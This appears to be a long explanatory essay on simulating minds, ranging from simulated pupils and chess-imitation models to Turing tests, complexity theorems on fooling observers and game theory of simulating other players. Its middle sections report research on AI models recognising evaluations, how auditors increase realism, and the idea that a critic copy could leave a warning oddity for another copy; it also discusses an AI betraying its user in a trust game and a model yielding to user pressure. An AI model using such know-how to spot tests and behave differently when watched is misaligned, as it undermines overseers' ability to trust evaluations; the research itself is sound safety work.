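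The researchers then repeated the questions that had triggered such lapses. In a subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original pupil, lapsed again 62% of the time when it saw only the question and 70% to 90% of the time when it also saw the earlier conversation. In a science lesson, the rate was 22% without the conversation and 33% to 47% with it. A simulation that passes a written test may therefore fail in the conversation it is meant to predict.

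Simulated pupils can also be too easy to teach. A pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger might change her mind if a teacher explains borrowing, but she has little reason to if the teacher only says "check your work". *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) found that language models often switch to the correct answer at about the same rate after either kind of feedback. Anyone who rehearsed an argument on such a simulation would overestimate how well the argument works. According to *StudentSim* (2026), teachers have also noticed that simulated students pay too much attention, show too little emotion and use language that is too sophisticated.

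### Chess players and weakened engines

Chess is a cleaner test because websites have recorded millions of games along with ratings of the players' strength. The strongest chess programs, called engines, play far better than any human. People often weaken them by limiting how far ahead they search.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) compared weaker versions of two chess engines, Stockfish and Leela, with Maia, a set of neural networks that were each trained to predict the moves of people at one skill level. Maia did worst when its network for strong amateurs (rated 1900) predicted the moves of much weaker players (rated 1100), but it still matched 46% of those moves. No version of either engine matched a higher percentage at any level of human skill.

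A chess engine with a limited search makes different mistakes from a beginner. An engine that searches three moves ahead finds every win within three moves and misses most longer ones. A beginner may overlook an immediate threat from a bishop on the far side of the board, yet have memorized a ten-move opening.

Newer models trained on human games have improved on Maia. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from fast online games.

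| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest | 79 million | 57.1% |

The smallest Maia-3 performs nearly as well as Allie with one-seventieth as many parameters. One reason Maia-3 does better than Maia and Maia-2 is that its input includes the last few positions of the game, which reveal something about the player's plans. The model in *Otter* (2026) matched 47.6% of moves when given only the current position and 55.2% when also given the earlier moves and the time on the clock.

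A match rate of 57% is better than it may sound. Players often have several reasonable moves, and the same person might choose differently on another day, so no model could match every move. Knowing who is playing has helped only a little in some tests. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), further training on individual players' games improved Maia-2's average accuracy by 0.5%.

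Weaker chess players are harder to predict, even for a model trained on their games. *Matilda* (2026) reports that the largest Maia-3 matched 52.1% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61.2% by those rated 2500 to 2800, although the rate fell to 58.0% for the very best. Strong players probably converge on the same good moves, while there are many ways to play badly. If the same is true of other skills, weaker targets may be harder to predict.

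The same kind of network can learn to play like an amateur or to beat grandmasters, depending on which games it learns from. Monroe and colleagues trained a network with the design behind Maia-3 on games that the chess engine Leela had played against itself, and this made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger.

### Whether larger models do better

Larger models are better at some kinds of imitation and worse at others, and some of the clearest evidence that they can be worse comes from studies of reading. Psychologists predict how long people will look at a word from its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability a language model gives the word. A word with a probability of one-half has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to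 Human Reading Times?*, found that the larger models in several families predicted reading times less well. One reason was that those models predicted names too well, while human readers still slowed down for them.

Models also tend to assume people choose more rationally than they do. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) asked models including GPT-4o to predict people's choices between gambles. The predicted choices were closer than people's real choices to those that would maximise average winnings. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 had the same bias in the Stanford economic games.

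On children's reading tests, scale has a small effect compared with the overall error. GPT-5.4 got 97.4% of Balog and Bakken's questions right and the smaller, older GPT-4o-mini got 95.8%, when both should have got about 69%.

Stronger models did better in other studies. In *Large Language Models Are Able to Downplay Their Cognitive Abilities*, Milička and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six. They tested whether the simulated child understood that someone else can hold a false belief, for example about where a toy is. As the simulated child got older, both models gave more correct answers and used more complex language. GPT-4 generally followed the development of real children more closely than GPT-3.5 did.

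*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that a model can simulate characters with different levels of ability, which is a more cautious claim than this section's title makes. Matching the overall ability of children at each age is easier than predicting which mistakes a particular child will make.

In the conversations with simulated pupils, more capable models generally repeated fewer of the lapses. The comparison is somewhat biased against GPT-5.3-chat, because Xu and colleagues chose cases where that model had already failed. When GPT-5.5 reasoned at length before replying, it lapsed slightly less often on single questions but more often in conversation.

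These results are consistent if greater capability helps a model use information about the target's limits but does not supply that information. The larger Maia-3 networks had millions of human moves to learn from, and GPT-4o had 40 exercises from each programming student. A model told only to play a fifth-grader has much less information and tends to rely on its own abilities. An exact copy of a weaker AI model avoids the problem because it makes the original's mistakes without anyone having to know what they are.

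## How realistic a simulation must be to go unnoticed

An exact copy of an AI model makes the same mistakes as the original, but it still needs a situation to respond to. To find out how the model would handle a fraudulent invoice, a simulator has to supply the invoice, the colleague who sends it and the accounting software. The copy may notice that these are simulated and behave differently from how the original would in a real fraud.

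How realistic a simulation must be depends on who might notice it. The simulated mind sees the setting the simulator provides. Outsiders see what the copy says or does and can compare it with the original. A person the simulator wants to influence sees only the message the simulator picked after its rehearsals.

The person being simulated is usually the observer least likely to notice. Suppose a seller rehearses with a crude model of a buyer that talks in clichés and has the wrong job. The buyer never sees the model, only an offer of $80 that looks like any other. He might still notice something odd in the message, such as a question about a daughter he doesn't have or a pitch that fits him suspiciously well. A more accurate simulation would make the mistaken question less likely but the suspicious pitch more likely.

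### Outsiders who compare the copy with the original

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave judges five minutes to chat with both at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, judges took it for the human 73% of the time. With the same instructions, the rate for Llama 3.1 405B was 56%. Without the instructions to play a character, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36%.

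A machine indistinguishable from people would score 50%. The score of 73% means the judges were responding to a real difference between the machine and the people but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Anyone who knew this could have reversed the judges' answers and been right 73% of the time.

Imitating someone the judge knows is harder than imitating an unnamed stranger. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Judges tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five, where chance was 20%. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time, and on two questions they chose one of the model's answers more often than his. Ordinary research participants did little better than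 chance.

A current model would probably fool more of the experts than GPT-3 did, but it might still not predict Dennett well. An expert who picks a machine's answer has found it plausible for Dennett, and many different answers are plausible for him. Predicting him requires the answer he would actually give.

### What the mind inside would see

Nick Bostrom argued in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) that a simulated world needs detail only where someone inside it is looking. The simulator can leave out the interior of the Earth and store distant stars in compressed form. It can make up what a microscope shows when someone looks through it, because the viewer usually can't check the image against the rest of the microscopic world. Bostrom would make an exception for computers and simulate them down to their logic elements, because people can check their results.

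Bostrom estimated that a brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second but that its senses take in only about 10⁸ bits a second. On those figures, simulating what people perceive would take very little computing compared with simulating their minds. The simulator could also fix mistakes after someone noticed them. If it kept track of everyone's beliefs, it would detect when someone had noticed an anomaly, and could then edit that person's brain or go back a few seconds and run them again in a way that avoids the problem.

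The comparison with the senses may understate how much computation the setting requires. Drawing one number on a screen takes very few bits, but if the number is the result of a week's computation, the simulator has to do that computation. The setting also has to stay consistent. If someone carves their initials into a tree, the initials must still be there ten years later, and must appear in every photograph taken of that part of the tree since. The simulator can put off deciding what is inside a sealed box, but the contents it chooses must match the box's weight and how it rattled.

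People inside a simulation might also search for flaws. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012), Beane, Davoudi and Savage calculated that if space were a cubic grid, the directions of the most energetic cosmic rays could reveal the grid's axes. A simulator that makes up detail on demand could hide this evidence, but only if it foresaw the experiment.

Bostrom's simulator reads people's beliefs to predict when they would notice missing detail, but reading beliefs may be harder than running the brains that hold them. A simulator that built minds by copying circuits it did not understand might not know when to add detail or which memory to edit.

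Correcting mistakes can also make a simulation worse at predicting the original. An edit has to remove the target's suspicion and all its effects, such as a general wariness, without changing anything else. Rewinding and trying again avoids the need for such an edit, but it biases the results. The remaining runs are those in which the target noticed nothing, so they over-represent moments when it was not paying attention. An inattentive target may also be easier to persuade.

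AI testers already go back and try again when a simulation arouses suspicion. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one AI model (the auditor) tests another (the target) by playing its users and making up the output of its software tools. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation, for instance after the target mentions that it may be in a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used a version of Petri at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They point out that the auditor may end up with a conversation in which it misses the target's suspicion, rather than one in which the target has none. They expected this effect to be minor with the models they tested, but it would be larger with a target that kept its suspicions to itself.

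### Fooling an observer with limited computing power

Real observers have limited computing power, and a series of theorems shows how much computing power a simulator needs to fool them. In the simplest version, a situation x is drawn at random, and the target says yes with probability g(x), while the simulator says yes with probability h(x). An observer uses a test f to pick out certain situations, such as those where the price is below $85, and checks whether the simulator says yes in them as often as the target does.

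Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved that for any target, any family of observers and any allowed error ε, there is a simulator such that every observer in the family finds

|E[f(x)g(x)] − E[f(x)h(x)]| ≤ ε

where E is the average over situations. If each observer's test is a circuit of at most s logic gates, the simulator needs at most s gates multiplied by a fixed power of 1/ε.

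This bound does not depend on the target's complexity, so a small simulator can fool small observers about a far more powerful target. But a simulator that fools them may still predict the target poorly. If the target's answers look like coin tosses to every observer in the family, the simulator can answer by tossing a coin. It will be wrong half the time, and none of the observers will be able to tell.

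One of the proofs builds the simulator by correcting it repeatedly. Suppose some observer can still tell the difference, because f(g − h) averages more than ε. The simulator adds a little of that observer's test to its own rule, making h′ = h + εf. (If the difference runs the other way, it subtracts.) Its squared error then falls by at least ε²:

E[(g − h′)²] = E[(g − h)²] − 2εE[f(g − h)] + ε²E[f²] ≤ E[(g − h)²] − ε²

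Trimming h′ to between 0 and 1 can only reduce the error further. The squared error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so after at most 1/ε² corrections no observer in the family can tell the two apart. An allowed error of 10% takes at most 100 corrections, and 1% takes at most 10,000. The simulator must run one more observer's test for each correction.

Longer answers take more computation to fake. For answers of ℓ bits, Jetchev and Pietrzak (2014), in *How to fake auxiliary input*, claimed that the simulator needs 2^(3ℓ)/ε² times as much computation as the observer. Skorski (2015), in *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited*, found flaws in that result, corrected the factor to 2^(4ℓ)/ε⁴, and gave a new method with a factor of 2^(5ℓ)/ε². Chen, Chung and Liao (2018), in *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input*, reduced the factor to 2^ℓ/ε², apart from logarithmic factors.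 They also proved that this is about the best possible for a simulator that can run the observers' tests but not look inside them, given one further mild restriction.

The computing power the simulator needs therefore grows in proportion to the observer's. Halving the allowed error quadruples it, and each extra bit in the answer doubles it. The following figures give the simulator's computing power as a multiple of the observer's, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

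| Length of the answer | Allowed error of 10% | Allowed error of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit (yes or no) | 200 | 20,000 |
| 10 bits | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 50 bits (roughly a ten-word sentence) | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁹ |

A guarantee that requires that much computing is useless for conversation. It requires so much because it has to cover every possible target, including those whose answers follow no pattern. Because people's replies follow patterns, a language model can go unnoticed in a five-minute chat with far less computing.

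The theorems also assume that the observer sees situations drawn at random, whereas a judge in a Turing test can choose revealing questions. And the theorems limit only what the observer learns from a single answer. Over 100 independent exchanges, small differences can add up to as much as 100 times the difference in one. To guarantee a total below 10%, the simulator must keep the difference in each exchange below 0.1%. By the 1/ε² rule, that takes 10,000 times as much computation as keeping a single exchange below 10%.

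### Measuring suspicion in AI models

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used for real tasks. Researchers use two main kinds of direct measurement to estimate it.

The simpler way is to look for suspicion that the model expresses unprompted, in its replies or its written reasoning. Souly and colleagues found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before replying, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. These figures are rough lower bounds on how often the models suspected a test, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the team could not see its reasoning.

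For the second measure, the realism win rate, researchers show the target a transcript of a test next to one of real use and ask which is more realistic. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the target picks the test, so 50% would mean it cannot tell them apart. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, consider this measure closer to an upper bound on the target's awareness of being tested. Nobody asks a model during a task whether the task is real, and it has no genuine transcript for comparison.

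The two bounds can be very far apart. In one experiment, the suspicion that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced fell below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but when asked directly, the model still identified the test in 89% of comparisons. Its real awareness during the test could be almost anywhere between the two.

A model can also mention the possibility that something is simulated without believing it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined the reasoning of eight recent models during simulated cybersecurity exercises. Most of the models considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. But all except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated. The question is reasonable here, since genuine cybersecurity exercises often contain simulated parts.

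### What added realism costs

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make Petri's tests more convincing by using more computation on each of the auditor's moves. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, drafts four versions of its next move, which might be a user's message or the output of a software tool. A separate copy of the target criticises each draft and explains how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the target picks the more convincing of the old and new versions. After two rounds, the four remaining versions are compared in pairs, and the winner goes to the target. Each turn takes 32 calls to a model instead of two.

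Like the corrections in the proof above, the method has the simulator consult the observer, find out what gave the imitation away, and fix that.

The researchers ran up to 149 tests on each of four targets.

| Target | Win rate before | Win rate after | Cost per test before | Cost per test after | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | $0.93 | $19.20 | 21 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | $1.44 | $33.80 | 23 |
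| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | $1.53 | $28.00 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | $0.83 | $23.90 | 29 |

When the tests cost about 20 times as much, Sonnet 4.6 identified 74% of them instead of 90%, and Opus 4.8 identified 93% instead of 98%. These costs are estimates that exclude waste from a flaw in how the researchers' code stored repeated text. The waste roughly doubled the cost of testing the two Claude models.

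In tests of Sonnet 4.6, running the target accounted for $2.09 of the $34.17 spent, or 6%. The rest went on the setting, which consisted of the auditor, the critics and the judges. Bostrom expected minds to cost more than their setting, but he counted other people as minds, whereas here the setting includes every person the target talks to. An exact copy of a mind costs as much to run as the original, but a copy in convincing surroundings can cost many times more.

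Revising drafts worked much better than choosing among them. On Sonnet 4.6, 16 rounds of revision to a single draft raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while picking the best of up to eight unrevised drafts barely raised it. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that each revision removes a flaw the critic identified, and that the improvements accumulate. A fresh draft is likely to contain the same kinds of flaw as the last one.

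The revised tests tended to drift from their purpose. Each test comes with an instruction about what to probe, but the most realistic next move often doesn't probe it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for following the instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, and by less for the other targets. Only about 9% of GPT-5.5's criticisms reflected the test's specific aim, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. A few of GPT-5.5's tests consisted of routine work until the turns ran out. Win rates also rose among the tests that kept to their purpose, so drift does not explain the gains in realism.

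Greater realism also changed how the targets behaved. In one test about nutrition, the original auditor played a user whose messages included a dozen myths and insults, and Sonnet 4.6 corrected all the myths. In the more realistic version, the user objected just once that an answer felt unfair, and Sonnet 4.6 dropped the most likely explanation and told the user they had done nothing wrong. Someone who had tested the model only with the original version would have concluded that it stands up well to pressure.

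A tester could use the same amount of computing for more attempts instead. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the ordinary auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it go back and try different approaches. This used somewhat more computing than the revision method, once the waste is excluded. They selected the most realistic conversation from each test, using separate comparisons so that luck would not inflate the win rate. For Sonnet 4.6, these conversations had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for the revision method and 9% for an ordinary test measured in the same way. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, they did no better than an ordinary test.

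The extra attempts were better than the revised tests at finding bad behaviour. For all three targets, the worst conversation from each set of attempts scored as more concerning. More attempts are probably a better use of the budget than more realism while models rarely adjust their behaviour to suit a test, but realism becomes more valuable if they start to.

### Suspicion of the task and suspicion of the setting

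A more realistic simulation can remove only some of a model's reasons for suspecting a test. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the setting. For example, the task might make a model suspicious if it is asked to make other AI models less likely to report wrongdoing, and the setting might do so if a software tool's output looks made up.

Researchers took records of their colleagues' work with Claude Code, a coding agent, and had an auditor model re-create those everyday tasks in a simulated setting that closely copied the agent's instructions and tools. When Claude models compared the re-creations with the real sessions, most picked out the simulation less often than they would have by guessing. The best, the preview of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The researchers then used the same setting for tasks that gave the model being tested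 a chance to sabotage safety research. All the models recognised these as tests more reliably, and they often gave the high stakes as the reason.

If the task itself makes the target suspicious, a simulator can't fix that by making the surrounding details more convincing. This may matter less than it seems, because a real request of the same kind might look just as suspicious. In that case, the target's wariness in the simulation accurately predicts how it would behave in reality.

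Newer models seem harder to fool even about the setting. Ahlqvist and colleagues started simulations from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared the results with the originals. Even with their better method, the simulations' win rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Since the task was the same in both transcripts, the setting must have revealed most of the simulations. The two studies used different simulated settings and questions, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from improvement in the models.

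Testers can also use real parts in place of imitations. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the target inside the actual software of a coding agent, such as Claude Code, while the auditor still supplied the users and the tool output. In coding tests, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only to 2% or 3% for the four other targets. Adding rounds of criticism and revision gave the best results for every target, including 9% for GPT-5.5. Testers can go further and replay real conversations, which leaves much less to fake.

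### When the target is stronger than its simulator

A mind inside a simulation is both the target and the observer, and the simulator has to imitate the world around it. In this case, the general theorems use a simulator with a multiple of the target's own computing power, so they don't guarantee that a simulator weaker than its target can go unnoticed.

This is partly a real limit. Trevisan and colleagues proved that for any cap on a simulator's size, there is something that no simulator within the cap can imitate well enough to fool a moderately larger observer. The observer in their proof detects the imitation because it is just large enough to compute the correct answers and compare them with the simulator's. A target could do the same by testing a simulated calculator on a problem that the target can solve but the simulator can't.

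*Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) gets around the limit by letting the simulator's size depend on what it has to imitate. The earlier proof fixes the size first and then constructs something slightly too complex for a simulator of that size. The paper shows that when the size can vary, some simulator of size s can fool every observer of size up to s¹⁰⁰, to within 10%.

The proof uses a series of sizes, each the hundredth power of the one before. At each size, either the simulator fools the observers one size up, or one of those observers supplies a correction that lowers the simulator's squared error by at least ε². For an error of 10%, there can be at most 100 such corrections, so the simulator must succeed at one of the first hundred or so sizes. But the sizes grow so fast that, for situations described by n bits, the upper limit on the simulator's size is n raised to the power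 10³⁰⁰. The theorem shows that a weaker simulator can sometimes fool a stronger observer, but it gives no practical way to build such a simulator.

How realistic a simulation must be seems to depend heavily on the target's strength. Ahlqvist and colleagues used Opus 4.7 as the auditor for three targets, with up to 11 rounds of revision.

| Target | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|
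| Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 83% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 35% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3% | 11% |

Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three, judged the simulations more realistic than real use, much as judges in the Turing test thought GPT-4.5 was the human. A smarter observer could have used that difference in realism to identify the simulations. Opus 4.7 identified nearly all the unrevised tests, even though the simulator was another copy of itself. It seems easier for a model to recognise a simulation than to produce one it would not recognise.

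Using a stronger simulator made less difference. When Opus 4.7 was the target in re-created coding sessions, the win rate was 15% with Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, 22% with Opus 4.7 and 17% with the newer Opus 4.8. With only 100 comparisons for each, these differences could easily be due to chance.

A weak simulator can partly compensate for its weakness by using the target's judgement. When Sonnet 4.6 simulated a world for Opus 4.8, copies of Opus 4.8 criticised its drafts, so it did not have to guess what the stronger model would find suspicious. This works only if the simulator can run the target or buy its replies. It also gives the target some control over its own test, because a critic could deliberately leave in a small oddity that another copy would recognise as a warning. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of such reasoning but did not investigate further.

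## When simulating another agent is worth its price

Even a simulator with ample resources may be better off not simulating another agent. A simulation is worth running only if it might change the simulator's decision, and if the improvement would be worth more than the resources the run uses. The target may also behave differently because it expects to be simulated, so working out what a simulation is worth takes game theory, which studies decisions that depend on what others decide.

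Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analyse games in which one player, the simulator, can pay a cost c to learn exactly which move the target will make. The simulator then makes its best reply. The target either doesn't know whether the simulator has paid or can't react to that.

The value of information is how much more the simulator expects to earn, before paying c, if it sees the target's move than if it has to choose blind. If the target makes move b with probability π(b), and the simulator earns u(a, b) by replying with a, then

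value of information = Σ π(b) maxₐ u(a, b) − maxₐ Σ π(b) u(a, b)

The first term uses the best reply to each move, and the second uses the single reply that does best on average. If the target always makes the same move, the two terms are equal, so even a perfect simulation has no value.

### The trust game

Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI system from a company called Bobble to manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble could have the AI take everything, in which case Alice would lose her $100,000 and Bobble would gain $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI's code in isolation and find out what it will do. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

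| Alice's choice | AI cooperates | AI betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate, then trust only if the AI will cooperate | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without simulation, the AI Bobble does better by betraying anyone who trusts it, so Alice walks away and neither earns anything. Letting Alice pay a fee to simulate Bobble does not simply fix this. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the fee and trust it without simulating it, and Bobble would then do better by betraying her. If she always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she would be wasting the fee.

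The game has an equilibrium in which both sides randomise and neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. Let d be the probability that the AI betrays. Alice expects 25(1 − d) − 100d from trusting and 25(1 − d) − 7 from simulating. She randomises only if these are equal, so 100d = 7 and d = 7/100.

Suppose Alice simulates Bobble with probability s and otherwise trusts blindly. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and an expected $150,000 × (1 − s) by betraying, which are equal when s = 5/6. Alice expects to gain $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, whereas both get nothing if she walks away.

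Each betrayal that Alice foresees saves her 100, so with a 7% chance of betrayal, the value of the information she gets from simulating is 7, which equals the price. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this equality holds in any equilibrium where the simulator simulates only some of the time.

The option to simulate makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the old outcome is still possible. If Bobble betrays at least 72% of the time, a simulation would find it cooperative too rarely to be worth $7,000, so Alice walks away without simulating it.

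### Why cheaper simulation is not used more often

The cost of simulation does not appear in the payoffs of Bobble, the AI, so it does not affect how often Alice must simulate to leave Bobble indifferent between betraying her and cooperating. If the cost falls, Bobble betrays less often and Alice simulates as often as before.

| Cost of simulation | AI betrays | Alice simulates | Alice's expected gain | Bobble's expected gain |
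|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 of the time | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 of the time | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 of the time | 6.25 | 25 |
| 25 | 20% or more | Never | 0 | 0 |

Simulation is never worth more than 20 to Alice, so she doesn't use it in the last row. When it costs less than 20, she gets the whole benefit of any fall in cost. In other games too, the simulator's strategy stays constant as the cost changes, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium jumps.

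The more tempted Bobble is to steal, the more often Alice has to simulate. If theft were worth 1,000 to Bobble instead of 150, Alice would have to simulate 97.5% of the time. So if their targets face the same temptation, a simulator with a low cost ratio may run no more simulations than one with a high ratio.

### Who gains from simulation

Simulation helps both sides in the trust game because only a lack of trust prevents them from cooperating. Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for games in which both players would gain if the target could visibly commit to a move in advance. In all such games, except some with tied payoffs, simulation creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to any they had without it, provided that simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

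When one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit from simulation. Suppose each player picks a number from 1 to 10. The target pays the simulator $1 if the numbers match, and the simulator pays the target $1 if they don't. Without simulation, a target that picks at random wins 80 cents a round on average, but free simulation lets the simulator win $1 every round.

Being able to simulate can also hurt the simulator, even if simulating is free and voluntary. The following game lists the simulator's payoff first.

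| | Target plays left | Target plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, left is better for the target whatever the simulator does, so the simulator plays down and gets 2. Free simulation adds a second equilibrium, in which the target plays right because it knows that the simulator will see this and play up. The simulator then gets only 1.

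Easy simulation hurts both players if their cooperation depends on privacy. Suppose two people can start a business that earns them 100 each, and one of them will keep her share in an account with a four-letter password. Her partner has no realistic chance of guessing it, since there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail. But if he could easily simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money. She expects this and refuses to start the business, so both miss out on 100.

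In some games, both players do best when simulation is neither free nor too expensive to use. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game that is unfair to the simulator if it never simulates and unfair to the target if it always does. Either player can refuse to play, so they cooperate only when simulation has an intermediate cost.

### Targets that randomise

A target can defend itself by making its move depend on a random source that the simulator can't copy. The simulation then reveals only the odds of each move. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, learning that a program plays each move a third of the time doesn't help an opponent.

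*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that simulation loses its benefit in the trust game when the simulated program can randomise unpredictably. In the paper's version, cooperation earns each side 20, betrayal costs Alice 100 and earns the other side 100, and simulation costs 2. Suppose the AI's owner starts with a program that always cooperates. He could lower its cooperation rate to 99%, and Alice would still trust it after simulating it. At 85%, trusting it would earn her 2 on average, just enough to cover the fee (20 × 0.85 − 100 × 0.15 = 2). But she can't recover the fee once she has paid it, so she will then trust any program that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time. The owner therefore lowers the rate to about 83.3%, where trust earns her nothing on average. Foreseeing this, Alice doesn't pay for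 a simulation and walks away, as she would if she couldn't simulate the program.

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the program partially. Suppose partial trust earns each side 10 if the program cooperates and loses her 25 if it betrays her. She then switches from full to partial trust when the cooperation rate falls below about 88%. The owner earns more from full trust, so he doesn't lower the rate any further, which leaves her a profit. In the resulting equilibrium, he uses the program with this cooperation rate 92% of the time and one that always betrays 8% of the time. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes gives partial trust without simulating. She expects to earn about 3.4 after paying for the simulations.

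Unpredictable randomness can also help both sides. In the password example, a randomly generated password protects the money even from a business partner who can simulate its owner, so the two can still work together.

### When both sides can simulate

If two agents try to predict each other by simulation, each simulation has to include the other agent's simulation, and so on without end. Researchers often study this problem with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, each player submits a program that can inspect the other's program before choosing.

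A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can make cooperation stable. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that two slightly different versions of it would defect against each other. It has been difficult to write programs that analyse an opponent's code more flexibly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which such analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a later tournament gave programs a built-in tool for simulating their opponents. Language models may make reading code more practical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that parsed an opponent's code and adapted to it.

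In 2019, Oesterheld found a simple way to stop two programs from simulating each other endlessly. With a small probability, say 5%, each program cooperates without simulating the other. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its move. Two such programs go through 19 nested simulations on average before one cooperates without simulating further, and each program above it in the chain then cooperates too.

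With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and the number of simulations can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. Each program passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates, so every chain of simulations ends. The programs can then sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Programs that rely on simulation can't sustain all of those outcomes without shared randomness.

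Agents can also together watch a simulation of themselves before they act. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show that a single simulation doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents who have watched it know that they are real, so they defect. The simulated agents therefore need a simulation to watch too, as do the agents inside that one. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device doesn't run another simulation. An agent can then never be sure whether it is real or a simulation that other agents are watching.

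Suppose that two agents each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that an agent who defects against a cooperator gets 5. Both agents cooperate unless they have seen someone defect. An agent considering defection has a 1% chance of being real, and would then gain 2 by defecting. It has a 99% chance of being in a simulation, where the agents watching would respond by defecting and it would lose 2. The agents care only about the real outcome, so threats to the copies have no effect. Cooperation is stable as long as the chance of being real is no more than half.

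Kovarik and colleagues prove that this set-up is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly with no fixed end. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real decision to the last. Like repeated games, it allows unfair arrangements, such as one agent insisting on exploiting the other whenever the number of simulations they have watched is divisible by ten. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma breaks down if everyone knows the maximum number of simulations. An agent that has watched that many knows it is real and defects, so the agents one level down have no reason to cooperate, and so on down to the deepest simulation. An uncertain limit can prevent this.

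### Why one-way access matters more than intelligence alone

Alice has an advantage over Bobble's AI, even if she isn't smarter, because she has its code and can pay someone to run it, while the AI can't run her. In the number-guessing game, a dull player who can see the target's pick wins every time, while even a brilliant player without access loses 80 cents a round if the target picks at random. If both sides have access, neither has this advantage, and the result depends more on which of many equilibria they settle on.

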